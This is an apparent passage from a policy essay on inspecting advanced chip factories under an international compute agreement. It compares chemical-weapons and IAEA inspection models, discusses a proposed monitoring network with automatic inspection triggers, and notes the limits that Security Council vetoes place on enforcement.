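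Inspections like those at chemical plants would not work for scanners. Five days' notice is reasonable at a large chemical plant because the equipment may hold traces of a forbidden product that are hard to remove, but a chip factory could ship the wafers and hide the reticles in that time. Occasional sampling also suits an industry with thousands of plants, whereas the most advanced chip factories are few enough to monitor continuously. The continuous data and surprise visits that the IAEA uses at enrichment plants are a better model for these factories.

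The Uppsala proposal relies mainly on a monitoring network rather than occasional visits. The network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing, as well as data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites to follow up anomalies and would routinely inspect the most important facilities. None of these data sources would reveal what a scanner prints, so a version for chip factories would also need exposure records.

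Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a challenge inspection of another member at 12 hours' notice, according to Wasil. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments tend not to use this right against a state with a powerful protector. They would therefore have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. At a chip factory, the trigger could be several hundred unexplained exposures on every layer of a design.

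An automatic trigger would get inspectors to the factory sooner, but governments would still have to act on the inspectors' findings. Wasil writes that the OPCW suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021 for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that Russia, which has a veto in the UN Security Council, backed Syria while the council blocked stronger measures. The United States and China have the same veto, and either could use it to protect its own factories.
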